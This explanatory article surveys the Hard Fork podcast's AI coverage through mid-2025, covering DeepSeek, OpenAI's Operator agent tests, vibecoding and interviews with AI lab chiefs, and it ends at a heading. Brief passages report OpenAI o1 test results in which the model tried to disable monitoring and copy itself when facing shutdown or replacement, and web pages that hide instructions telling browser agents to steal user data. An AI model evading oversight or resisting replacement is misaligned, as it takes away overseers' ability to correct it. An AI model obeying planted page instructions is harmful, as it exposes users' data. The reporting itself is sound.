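# The Hard Fork podcast in 2025: DeepSeek, AI agents, AGI timelines and AI welfare

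## The show, its hosts and their views on AI risk before 2025

Hard Fork was a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer, launched it in October 2022. It began as a general tech show but came to focus largely on artificial intelligence, and its guests included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The hosts left in 2026 to start their own media company.

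Roose started at the Times covering Wall Street, then left for New York magazine and a documentary TV series. He became a Times columnist in 2017, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026). Before Hard Fork, he wrote *Futureproof*, a book on living with automation, and hosted *Rabbit Hole*, an audio series about internet radicalization. Newton covered the Arizona legislature before he moved to technology. He worked at The Verge from 2013 to 2020, then left to write Platformer.

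In his farewell post, *Leaving The Times*, Roose recalls that he and Newton first pitched a three-host roundtable called "Not Gonna Make It," on crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse, and the Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher left her own Times podcast, which freed up a feed for a tech show. The name Hard Fork is also crypto slang, for a rule change that splits a blockchain in two. Within weeks of the launch, Elon Musk bought Twitter and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newton kept breaking stories about the Twitter takeover, Roose had sources on ChatGPT, and as the audience grew they decided to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI."

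The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* covered AI in its first month, when it interviewed the entrepreneur behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In late 2024 it mixed AI with other subjects. Of its 17 episode titles from September through December, 12 name an AI subject, and all 12 also name something else, such as TikTok, Uber or the search for Bitcoin's inventor. The November 1 title includes "We Are Not Ready for A.G.I." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though speakers on the show defined it in different ways.

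A typical episode mixed the week's news, an interview and a product that one of the hosts had tried. The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*, from May 31, 2024, has all three. The hosts first discussed Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, which had recommended eating at least one small rock a day. They then interviewed Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The last segment was on AI safety, the research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Newton began it by describing the roughly 40 minutes he had spent with OpenAI's new voice assistant, which misidentified his microphone but correctly identified his headphones. OpenAI then withdrew his access for "safety reasons."

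### Two disclosed interests

The hosts told listeners about two interests in the companies they covered. The older one dates from late December 2023, when The New York Times, which publishes the show and employs Roose, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. This meant the Times was suing a company the hosts discussed often. In early January 2024, the paper ran a Hard Fork segment in which Roose and Newton explained the case.

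The other disclosure is Newton's. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, his boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, having found the job independently, and the two live together and share household expenses. They got engaged in February 2026. Newton writes that his partner will not be a source or pass him confidential information, and he links to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. The disclosure could not have begun before January 2025. All of Newton's statements in the rest of this section predate the job, one of them by only a month.

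Views the hosts expressed in a given episode may have been provisional. In their joint interview with Longform, Roose said that print pieces feel permanent, whereas on the show "we can change our minds." He was happy to tell listeners that he didn't know what to make of something and that they should ask him again in a month.

### Roose, 2023–2024

Roose's views on AI risk effectively date from Valentine's Day 2023. Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Roose tried it after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the limits of what it would say. In The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), a podcast interview a week later, he described a conversation of about two hours and 10,000 words in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and made romantic advances to him. He called it "very creepy."

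The show covered it immediately. The New York Times' description of the February 17 episode, *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023), called Bing's AI "more powerful — and unsettling — than we thought." The New York Times' description of the following week's episode, *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023), said Bing was not sentient but was "more than glorified autocomplete." Neither description can be attributed to Roose personally, but both show the tone of the coverage.

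The best source for what Roose himself feared is the Batson interview of May 2024. Roose told Batson that the Sydney encounter had "totally changed my life," and that when he went to Microsoft afterwards to ask why it had happened, the top people there had no idea. "That was what fueled my anxiety," he said. The chatbot's unhinged behavior mattered less to him than the fact that nobody could explain it, which is a narrower fear than the Sydney story usually suggests. He was speaking fifteen months after the event, however, and what he had learned since may have influenced his account.

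It does explain why he got so excited about Batson's work. Batson does interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. He compared a language model to a box full of flashing green lights. Researchers had hoped that each light, or artificial neuron, would stand for one idea, but that turned out to be wrong, so his team looked for patterns of neurons that fire together. They recorded a huge number of the model's internal states, trained a "dictionary" that breaks each state down into a few patterns, and searched the data for what activated each pattern. In Claude 3 Sonnet they found about 10 million of these patterns, which they call features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was mentioned in English or Korean or shown in a photograph. When the team strengthened this feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.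 This suggests the feature helps produce the model's answers and doesn't merely show up alongside them.

Batson thought the easiest use for safety was monitoring, because a feature for scam emails would be active whenever the model was writing one, no matter how a user had tricked it into doing so. Roose said Batson's colleague Chris Olah had told him that there might be billions of features, and that finding them all would cost far more than building the model. Batson agreed that scaling up the current method would be prohibitively expensive, and hoped for better methods. Roose most wanted to know how a chatbot slips from one persona into another, and Batson thought the field was "headed towards" an answer.

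Roose said the research had made him a little less anxious. In the next segment, he said his P(doom), or estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, was "still hovering roughly where it was," but he didn't give a number. When Newton asked for his view of AI safety in general, though, Roose said he was becoming "a little bit more optimistic" because governments and international bodies had moved surprisingly fast. Sixteen leading AI companies had just made voluntary safety pledges in Seoul, the US had a new AI Safety Institute, and a California bill, SB 1047, would require strict safety testing of the largest models. Roose said that not long before, hardly anyone had taken the subject seriously except effective altruists, a few reporters and some science fiction fans.

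But Roose also thought institutions would be nervous if a world-changing breakthrough were close, so he took their nervousness as a sign that the next models would be very powerful. He became more confident in the response while also expecting more powerful models, which may be why his P(doom) didn't change.

By the end of 2024, Roose was, if anything, more critical of the people sounding the alarm. In late November he and Newton went to the Curve, a conference in Berkeley that the organizers had meant for every camp in the AI debate. Most attendees expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, to arrive soon. On the December 6 episode of Hard Fork, in a segment titled "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?", Roose described a poster where attendees could pin their forecasts. People in these circles usually forecast AGI timelines, or when AGI will arrive.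 The forecasts on the poster extended to the year in which a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, would surround the sun, and a surprising number of the pins were in the 2030s and 2040s.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was there to debate a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, who argued that AI is more or less a normal technology. Roose called Kokotajlo a "former Hard Fork guest," so he had been on the show before that December. He returned in April 2025.

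Roose was impressed by a three-hour role-playing exercise set in 2027, in which the player acting as Elon Musk persuaded the player acting as Donald Trump to nationalize the three leading American AI labs and put Musk in charge. It struck him that people who are "in the room" for real AI policy found this plausible. But he said the weekend as a whole had not really changed his view of where AI was heading. He thought the safety camp had a messaging problem and a record of false alarms. Some of them had warned that GPT-2, an early forerunner of ChatGPT, would be dangerous, and it wasn't. Most people see scams, deepfakes and some threat to their jobs, but nothing existential, and Roose wanted "better evidence" from those who predict worse. He also suggested, half-jokingly by his own description, that somebody make a good film about it. He vouched for the safety camp's sincerity but left open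 whether they were right, saying their fears "might never materialize."

### Newton, 2023–2024

Newton, who had no encounter like Roose's with the chatbot Sydney, repeatedly brings up the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI. He and Roose had recorded an interview with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, two days before the board fired him. Altman got his job back within days and returned to Hard Fork in June 2025.

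Newton's view of the firing is clearer in the safety segment of May 31, 2024. Helen Toner, one of the board members who had voted Altman out, had just said publicly that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board. Newton said this would have been a delightful surprise at an ordinary startup. But OpenAI was supposed to be a nonprofit that managed risky releases with great care, so he found it "very revealing" that Altman had behaved like any other tech founder. He was just as annoyed with Toner, because the conversation would have been very different if she had said this the previous November. He thought the board's failure to explain itself properly had made the whole AI safety movement look like "a bunch of nerds" afraid of a ghost in the machine. He shared much of the movement's complaint about OpenAI but thought it had badly damaged its own case.

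Roose asked Newton whether he felt safer than a year earlier. "Not really. Well, yes and no," Newton said. Safety advocates had persuaded governments to take the subject seriously, and he expected some good to come of that. But he also pointed to OpenAI, which had once promised caution and was now "racing at 100 miles an hour." It had just disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on how to control much more capable AI. He was also wary of the company's new safety committee, which included Altman. Above all, he said he didn't know what GPT-4's successor would be able to do or whether it would feel safe.

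Newton was still somewhat skeptical of the technology itself that spring. He said Google's advice to eat rocks showed that large language models "truly do not know anything" and were "simply reshuffling words" from the internet. Roose immediately disagreed, saying that other AI search products did not make such stupid mistakes and that Google's model was just worse.

Six months later Newton's views had changed, in large part because of the Curve. He told Hard Fork that he had never spent so much concentrated time with people who take it for granted that superintelligence is almost here. Until then he hadn't been "totally committed" to the idea that it could arrive within about five years. He left "just taking AI more seriously," and planned to focus on it more in his reporting. He best remembered a session by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that a superintelligent AI would almost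 certainly enslave or kill everyone. Newton placed him at one extreme of the debate but thought Yudkowsky had been early to see a lot of harms that were now appearing.

Newton argued that this community was worth listening to because it had predicted very powerful models more than a decade earlier, and those models had arrived. In the same conversation, Roose used the GPT-2 scare to make nearly the opposite point. The community was right that capabilities would grow but, in the case of GPT-2, wrong about how soon they would become dangerous. Newton allowed that progress might still hit a limit nobody had foreseen. He had changed his mind after a weekend with people who nearly all agreed with one another, and he described no new technical result.

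Newton made the case at length in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published on December 5, 2024. He divides AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous," and places himself in the second group. Most of his evidence supports the claim that AI is real. He cites ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and tech companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, and lists ten things AI did in 2024, from speeding up drug discovery to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

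The evidence for "dangerous" is thinner. Newton quotes Amazon's chief security officer, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, but the figure doesn't separate out attacks that involved AI. He also cites test results from the model card, the technical document OpenAI published with its o1 model. When o1 was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself elsewhere in 2%. Newton thought the results were "probably no reason to panic," since the tests had given the model free rein to be devious, but he thought they should give people pause. He says his most concrete fear is the day when anyone can download a model that capable onto a laptop.

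Newton's main target is Gary Marcus, a psychologist and neural scientist who has long argued that language models are overhyped. Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, but GPT-4 got them all right. Newton writes that critics like Marcus are "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while its builders raise the ceiling. As an example, he mentions people who dwell on AI failing to see that the Onion was joking about eating rocks. Newton had done the same on the show in May.

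Newton includes Marcus's reply that companies train new models on the exact examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations. This is the crux of the dispute, because if Marcus is right, passing his old tests is weak evidence of general ability, but Newton doesn't address it. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus granted that some of the essay was "dead-on" but ranked it among Newton's most poorly considered.

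Newton stated flatly that AI would transform human life, but he wrote that no one knows for sure whether language models will lead to superintelligence. He thought it was fine to hope that progress would stall, as long as people also spent some time planning for a world where it didn't.

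## DeepSeek and the first AI agents: news analysis and product tests

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Roose and Newton recorded an unscheduled Hard Fork episode, *Your Guide to the DeepSeek Freakout* (2025), about a Chinese AI company that had grown out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's free app had reached number one in Apple's US App Store, and American tech stocks were falling. Roose called it "a big moment in the history of AI development." Newton said early on that he would be looking for reasons not to freak out. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was down about 18% during the recording and closed down 17%, losing nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

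### What DeepSeek had built

DeepSeek had released two models in about a month. V3, from late December, was a basic chatbot model, similar to Claude or Google's Gemini. Roose said people had noticed it because of how DeepSeek made it: with weaker chips and, by the company's account, for just $5.5 million in training costs. US export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so DeepSeek had used one that Nvidia designed to stay within the rules. Roose thought an equivalent OpenAI model would cost something like 100 times as much to train, though he advised taking DeepSeek's number "with a grain of salt."

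DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculates the number by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. That covers the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. Roose said he meant the raw cost of the run, so he used the figure fairly. His hundredfold comparison is less well supported. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make the gap less than tenfold. As a competitor, Amodei had reason to play DeepSeek down, but OpenAI had published no figure that would support the larger ratio.

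R1 came out on January 20. It is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 a few months earlier. DeepSeek took the base version of V3, gave it math and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. In an early experiment, this alone led the model to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its own steps. The team reported in Nature in September 2025 that R1's training had cost $294,000 on top of V3's. The two runs together cost less than $6 million.

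Roose thought the app had turned interest into panic. It was free, had no ads and displayed R1's reasoning as it worked, while OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's. Newton compared using a chatbot to throwing a penny into a fountain, making a wish and seeing what you get. With R1, you could see how the model had interpreted the question, which made it easier to ask a good follow-up. He suspected that every AI company would copy this. Within a month, OpenAI was showing fuller summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic had released a Claude model that displayed its own, though Anthropic later switched to summaries too.

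### Three alarmed groups

Roose said investors were the most alarmed. They had assumed that building a leading model took billions of dollars and the best chips, which kept competitors out. If a little-known company could match those models for a few million dollars, many more companies would compete and everyone would have to charge less. Someone at a big tech company had told him that many of its customers were already asking whether they could save 80% by switching from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's.

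Some people feared that a Chinese company might reach AGI first and that Chinese censorship would be built into technology used worldwide. R1, for example, refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Newton thought that worry was reasonable, but he urged caution whenever someone used China as a reason to speed up the AI race. He said many of these people had made investments that would pay off handsomely in a long conflict with China. He didn't name any of them, and a financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

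R1 alarmed AI safety researchers because it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a user or withdraw the model, but it can't do either once people have their own copies. Users can also train the safeguards out of those copies. Roose said safety experts had warned for years that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, and that if future versions of R1 were dangerous, no single country or group of companies could control them. One of the hosts added that American labs at least employ safety researchers, while DeepSeek had said nothing about its approach to safety.

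This was close to what Newton had feared in December, a model as capable as o1 that anyone could download onto a laptop. R1, released less than seven weeks later, was roughly that capable. The full model was far too big for a laptop, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that could fit on one. Yet Newton was the calmer of the two hosts, and his reasons were mostly about business.

### Newton's reasons for calm

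Newton pointed out that AI had been getting cheaper for a long time. He cited a chart from Ethan Mollick, a former guest, which showed that the cost of running some models had fallen a thousandfold in a couple of years. He also argued that the giant data centers would not go to waste if training got cheaper, because the same chips can answer users' questions. He didn't think DeepSeek proved that export controls had failed, because the company would have wanted more chips, if only to serve its new users.

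He also said that much of DeepSeek's work was "a fancy ripping off" of American techniques, and that DeepSeek's costs were low because everyone else had already spent heavily. But he added that open models were now catching up faster, which made it harder for the leading labs to defend their position, roughly as investors had feared.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had posted about the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes more efficient, people use so much more of it that the savings disappear. The hosts noted that you would expect him to say this while investors were selling his stock. So far, spending has gone the way he and Newton suggested. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, much more than the year before, and that October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. In October 2026, a New York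 Times headline described "skyrocketing growth and spending plans" in Anthropic's filing to go public. A cheap Chinese model clearly did not destroy the demand for chips, though this doesn't prove that the spending will pay off. Newton was also right about open models. As of late 2026, the best ones are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models.

The hosts were less reliable on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's ability. Roose said DeepSeek had shown that you could distill a model like Meta's Llama into something smaller and cheaper. The R1 paper instead describes distilling R1 into small existing models, including versions of Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek put together with R1.

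By the regular episode that Friday, Hard Fork's *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), OpenAI had said there was evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission. The hosts, one of whose employers was suing OpenAI over its training data, greatly enjoyed the accusation. When R1 went through peer review at Nature, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training it on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included text generated by OpenAI's models.

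### Jordan Schneider on DeepSeek in China

The guest that Friday was Jordan Schneider, who had run the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk for eight years. He described DeepSeek as an oddity in China. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei had far more money and had been trying to build their own OpenAI since ChatGPT came out, but he thought they were bad at organizing the kind of research that leads to breakthroughs. DeepSeek had its hedge fund's money and no direct pressure to make a profit. It also hired differently. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* quotes the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, on wanting people without "baggage," and a headhunter who said more than eight years' experience ruled a candidate out.

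Roose asked what DeepSeek wanted, since it had no obvious business model. Schneider's best guess was that its people were "dreamers," like OpenAI between 2017 and 2022, who wanted to build AGI, make it cheap and work out the rest later. He admitted there wasn't much data beyond two long interviews with Liang and employees' online posts.

Schneider expected the Chinese government to start paying attention to DeepSeek, which had gone mostly unnoticed until then. ByteDance's founder, who had posted in favor of free expression in the early 2010s, publicly apologized in 2018 and promised to adhere to socialist values. The ride-hailing company Didi was removed from app stores after it listed its shares in the West against the government's wishes. Schneider thought DeepSeek would now have to act as a national champion, with government contracts that would distract it from research. He called the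 Tiananmen questions "a bit of a red herring," at least as a guide to who would win. He argued that censorship doesn't have to make Chinese models stupid, as people used to predict, because Claude refuses to say racist things and is still smart.

Elon Musk and others had suggested that DeepSeek secretly had banned chips. Schneider said it was impossible to know and left the question to US intelligence. But he didn't think DeepSeek had changed the competition much. He assumed Chinese engineers were good enough to keep matching American models soon after release. Running those models for huge numbers of people would be harder because it takes chips, and Liang had said that export controls were what held DeepSeek back. A later Council on Foreign Relations interview with Schneider is titled *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

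Roose wasn't convinced. He had heard from people he trusted that more efficient methods might let a very powerful model run on a MacBook, and he wondered whether Western companies stressed the importance of chips to reassure themselves and the market. If such models could run on laptops, nobody could control their spread. Schneider thought this future had become perhaps 10 percentage points more likely, but he argued that Nvidia would have fallen by much more than about 15% if chips were about to stop mattering. That is a fair reading of what investors believed that week, though investors had little expertise in how small a model can get.

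Newton said DeepSeek had made an efficient version of what American companies had trained nine to 12 months earlier. He said he would worry that America was losing if China built a virtual coworker first. Roose didn't see how a six-month lead would help anyone, and Schneider mostly agreed. He expected a country's gains from AI to depend as much on how well its schools, regulators and workers adapted as on who built the best model.

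### Testing Operator

The next segment was about AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by using a web browser. AI companies had been promising them for months. OpenAI had just launched its first, Operator, for subscribers to the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, and both hosts paid for it and used it for a couple of days.

Operator opened a browser on OpenAI's servers, displayed it inside the user's own browser, and navigated websites by moving the mouse, clicking and typing. Software normally exchanges data with a website through an API, a structured channel that somebody has to build. APIs are much faster, but many sites lack one for a given task, and OpenAI wanted an agent that could use anything a person could.

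| Task | Host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find walking tours in London on TripAdvisor | Newton | Done in a couple of minutes, though he could have done it faster |
| Buy groceries on Instacart | Newton | Looked for milk in Des Moines, then entered a San Francisco store as the delivery address; he had to take over |
| Buy a domain name and set up web hosting | Roose | Did about 90%; he entered his card and address and chose a hosting plan |
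| Send a colleague lunch through DoorDash | Roose | Ordered two small tacos for two people, then agreed it should order more |
| Fill out paid online surveys | Roose | Earned $1.20 in about 45 minutes |
| Play online poker | Roose | Refused |
| Fetch his Times articles for his website | Roose | Could not open the Times site |

Newton thought Operator failed at Instacart because its server was in Iowa. Instacart's site prompts new customers for their location, but Operator never asked Newton for his. He said the errand took at least 10 times as long as doing it himself. OpenAI had suggested the task, and Instacart's chief executive sat on OpenAI's board.

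Roose compared Operator to a new and very insecure intern. It kept asking him questions, such as whether he wanted a .com or a .net, until he told it to make reasonable decisions and interrupt him only when it was stuck. That instruction may explain some of the difference between the hosts' results, but they didn't try each other's tasks, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from that of the website or luck. Trials like theirs can show that an agent is able to do a task, and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, like a server in Iowa. They can't show how often the agent succeeds, or whether it would be useful to people who don't review software for a living.

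Newton cited OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks on which Anthropic's agent had scored 14.9% the previous fall and OpenAI's scored 38.1% three months later. He called 38.1% a failing grade but thought that at the same rate of improvement, computers would soon be very good at using themselves. The improvement was smaller than this comparison made it seem, because Anthropic had also reported a score of 22% when it gave its model more steps.

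Roose was "not particularly bullish," mainly because he expected websites to fight back. Publishers charge advertisers on the assumption that people see the ads, so he thought they would object if a tenth or more of their visitors turned out to be bots. Reddit and YouTube were already blocking Operator. Roose also said safety experts were very worried about letting models act on their own, since a future agent told to make money might steal cryptocurrency. Newton thought Operator would remain a tech demo until it could use your own browser, where you are already logged in and your card is saved, but he saw that this would be a much bigger security risk.

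### Vibecoding and later tests

The show's notes for February 7 linked to an article about another OpenAI tool, titled "ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent." Two weeks later, in Hard Fork's *How Based is Grok 3?* (2025), Roose introduced his new enthusiasm, vibecoding. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined the term that month for describing the program you want and letting AI write it. Roose had made a podcast summarizer, a tool that put his bookmarks from X into a spreadsheet, and an app to tell him whether things would fit in his trunk. He called this "software for one" because no company would ever bother to make it.

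On air, Roose presented Newton with Hot Tub Time Machine, a website that sends reminders about hot tub maintenance, each with a poem. He had built it in about half an hour without writing any code. When Newton pressed the test button, an email arrived. Roose said the tools still needed help with logins and databases, and that as a non-programmer he couldn't tell whether the AI had put something malicious in the code. Newton was more worried about professional programmers. He had read a blog post about junior developers who supervise AI without understanding what it writes. He didn't mind if most engineers worked like that, but he wanted "a solid core of people" who understood the systems in detail, because otherwise we would have to trust AI to explain itself.

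Roose's column on the subject, which The Irish Times ran as *Not a Coder?* (2025), includes more of his failures. He struggled for weeks with a program to answer his email in his own style. When he had AI build a website for a local tire shop, it made up customer reviews. Another project left out about half of a long story he gave it. His main example, LunchBox Buddy, took about 10 minutes to build. It suggests a school lunch based on a photo of your fridge, and it recommended a generic turkey sandwich.

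Marcus, in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, replied that this was mostly regurgitation. He quickly found existing code on GitHub that turned photos of fridges into recipes, and presumed the models had trained on it or something similar. He also argued that getting software 80% right is often easy compared with the last 20%, and that a non-coder would be helpless when the program broke or needed maintenance. Marcus overstated how little Roose knew, since Roose had told listeners about writing small JavaScript projects as a teenager. But he was right that LunchBox Buddy is very weak evidence about whether AI can write original software. It is better evidence for Roose's more modest claim that amateurs can now get small tools they could not have built before, whether or not similar apps already exist.

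In its March 7 episode, *Is Google Search Cooked?* (2025), Hard Fork played voice mails from listeners about what they had vibecoded. People whose projects never worked were presumably less likely to call in.

Browser agents improved more slowly. In July, OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT Agent, as Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) reported. In October it released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, much as Newton had wanted in January. After a few hours with it, Newton wrote in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* that the agent would try to shop on Instacart for you "with excruciating slowness, and probably not to your specifications." The security problem had also become more concrete. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that tell a visiting agent to steal the user's data, and nobody had a foolproof defense. The developer Simon Willison,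 whom Newton quoted, thought Atlas's main defense was having users watch everything the agent did.

Coding agents improved faster. In January 2026, Newton told listeners he had built a complete personal website in about an hour with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026). By the end of that year, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

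## What people inside the AI companies told the show

Between late February and late June 2025, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all came on the show. Roose and Newton could test a browser agent themselves, but they had to ask these executives what the leading labs expected next. The executives all had products to sell and governments to persuade.

### Dario Amodei on China and the Paris summit

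Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) came out on February 28, four days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could answer immediately or reason first. Amodei discussed the model, the AI race with China, and his hopes and fears for the next two years.

Amodei was disappointed by the AI Action Summit, held in Paris earlier that month. The summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul had concentrated on safety, while Paris was largely about investment and adoption. In a passage that Reece (2025) quoted on his blog, Amodei warned public officials and company leaders that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back on what they had said. He said that after Paris "some people are going to look like fools," and that he didn't want to look like one himself.

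Amodei chose those years because Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. The company called the summit a missed opportunity. It wanted governments to work on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks, and on what could be the largest change to the global labor market in human history. Amodei deserves some credit for attaching dates to his warning, because people can check them. Anthropic also had an interest in officials believing that something enormous was coming, since it was one of the few companies building it.

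The same goes for China. In his January essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued for strict chip export controls, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He may well have been right, but a listener couldn't tell from his sincerity alone. What a company gives up is better evidence. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), ten days after the Hard Fork episode, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude. A company gives something up by delaying a release, though this is also his own account.

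### Demis Hassabis on AGI and risk

In Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), Roose and Newton interviewed Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at Google's headquarters during its annual developer conference. Before the interview, the hosts disagreed about what they had just seen there. Roose thought Google was becoming "AGI-pilled," because executives who used to chuckle at AGI now talked about it openly, while Newton saw a company adding AI to its existing products. When they asked Hassabis about the phrase, he said it was maybe the right one. His answer is weak evidence, since he had good reason to agree that his division had become central to Google.

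The day before, Hassabis had appeared on stage with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Both put AGI at around 2030, as Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported, but Brin said just before and Hassabis just after, and Brin accused Hassabis of sandbagging. The hosts asked what one man was seeing that the other wasn't, since both presumably had access to the same research and plans.

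Hassabis said the gap was small. When he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he expected AGI to take about 20 years, and he now put most of the probability between five and ten years away. He said AGI would have to do everything the human brain can do, even in theory. A system that matched a typical person would be a big economic milestone but wouldn't qualify. Current systems could help solve a mathematical conjecture, he said, but they couldn't come up with one as important as the Riemann hypothesis. They were also inconsistent. An average person could find trivial flaws in them, whereas even top experts should struggle to find any in an AGI.

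So he was predicting something harder than what many other people call AGI, and by their definitions he would presumably have named an earlier date. A year later he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

The hosts pressed him hardest about AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs through a kind of evolution. One Gemini model proposes many variations on a program, a stronger model helps pick the promising variations, and a scoring function decides which go into the next round. Google had used it on chip design, data center scheduling and matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training AI. It had also kept the system to itself for months. One host had spoken to an AI safety person who worried that if Google did the same with AGI, the public might not find out until long after it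 existed.

Hassabis replied that AlphaEvolve still had a human in the loop and only shaved a few percentage points off existing tasks. He said a company has to weigh careful internal testing against the benefits of outside criticism. The host pointed out that Google had been using AlphaEvolve in private, not just testing it, including to train AI models more efficiently. Hassabis said he didn't know the details of how his company had handled those first months, and added that AlphaEvolve was separate from Gemini for now. But DeepMind had credited AlphaEvolve with cutting Gemini's training time by 1% when it announced the system a week earlier. The hosts didn't raise this, and they moved on without learning whether Google would tell the public about an AGI.

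They also told Hassabis that people in AI seemed to talk about safety less as the models got stronger, including at the previous day's keynote. He said DeepMind was as committed as ever. He had once thought it might be better to keep AI in the lab, but had come to believe that companies learn things from millions of users that no testing team could find. He expected things to get "very serious" in two or three years, when agents would be really capable. By then, he thought, the field would need much better research on how to control them, international norms, and safety benchmarks that didn't yet exist. He hoped AGI would take longer, to give countries time to cooperate.

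This is the most useful thing he said about risk, partly because it didn't help his company. He is a chief executive selling agents, and he said when he expected them to become dangerous and admitted that nobody had agreed on how to test them. The hosts asked about export controls and China, which he called a complicated trade-off. They didn't ask what Google would do if the two or three years passed and the benchmarks still didn't exist.

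One host said one person at a startup now did work that had taken 75 people at a data science company, and asked what the other 74 were supposed to do. Hassabis suggested they might found startups of their own. He said he had seen no hard numbers on AI taking graduates' jobs, and that DeepMind had no plans to hire fewer engineers. He expected "radical abundance" in the long run and left the question of who gets what to politics, and the hosts did not challenge this.

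### The live show

On June 24, nearly 700 people came to the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco for Hard Fork Live, the show's first taping with a live audience. Tickets had sold out before the hosts announced any guests. The other guests were San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie; the Stripe chief executive, Patrick Collison; and Kathryn Zealand, whose company Skip makes powered trousers for people who have trouble walking.

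The hosts were backstage, taking off the trousers they had just modeled, when they met Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton recalls that Altman asked for "interesting questions only." Newton promised to try and told Altman he was welcome to troll him on stage, to which Altman replied, "I don't strike first. But I do strike back."

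The hosts went back out to thank their families and talk for a few minutes about OpenAI's year. Before they could, Altman and Lightcap walked on and sat down, and one of them said that people backstage had pushed them out. Newton first thought it was a production mistake, but he and Roose later concluded that nobody had told the guests to go on and that they were trying to rattle the hosts.

Altman soon asked whether the hosts were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy." He meant the Times's lawsuit, in which the paper's lawyers wanted OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. Lightcap had attacked the request in a blog post that month. Newton explained in Platformer that the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted articles, so the Times would want to see what it had written. Altman had a point about privacy,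 but the Times didn't make the request because it disliked privacy.

When Altman asked Roose what he thought of the company's position, Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired. Newton said he was an independent contractor with a newsletter. Both hosts said they had no part in the case. The closest anyone came that night to discussing the substance of the lawsuit was one host's remark that it must be really hard when someone uses your data in a way you don't want.

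#### What Altman and Lightcap said

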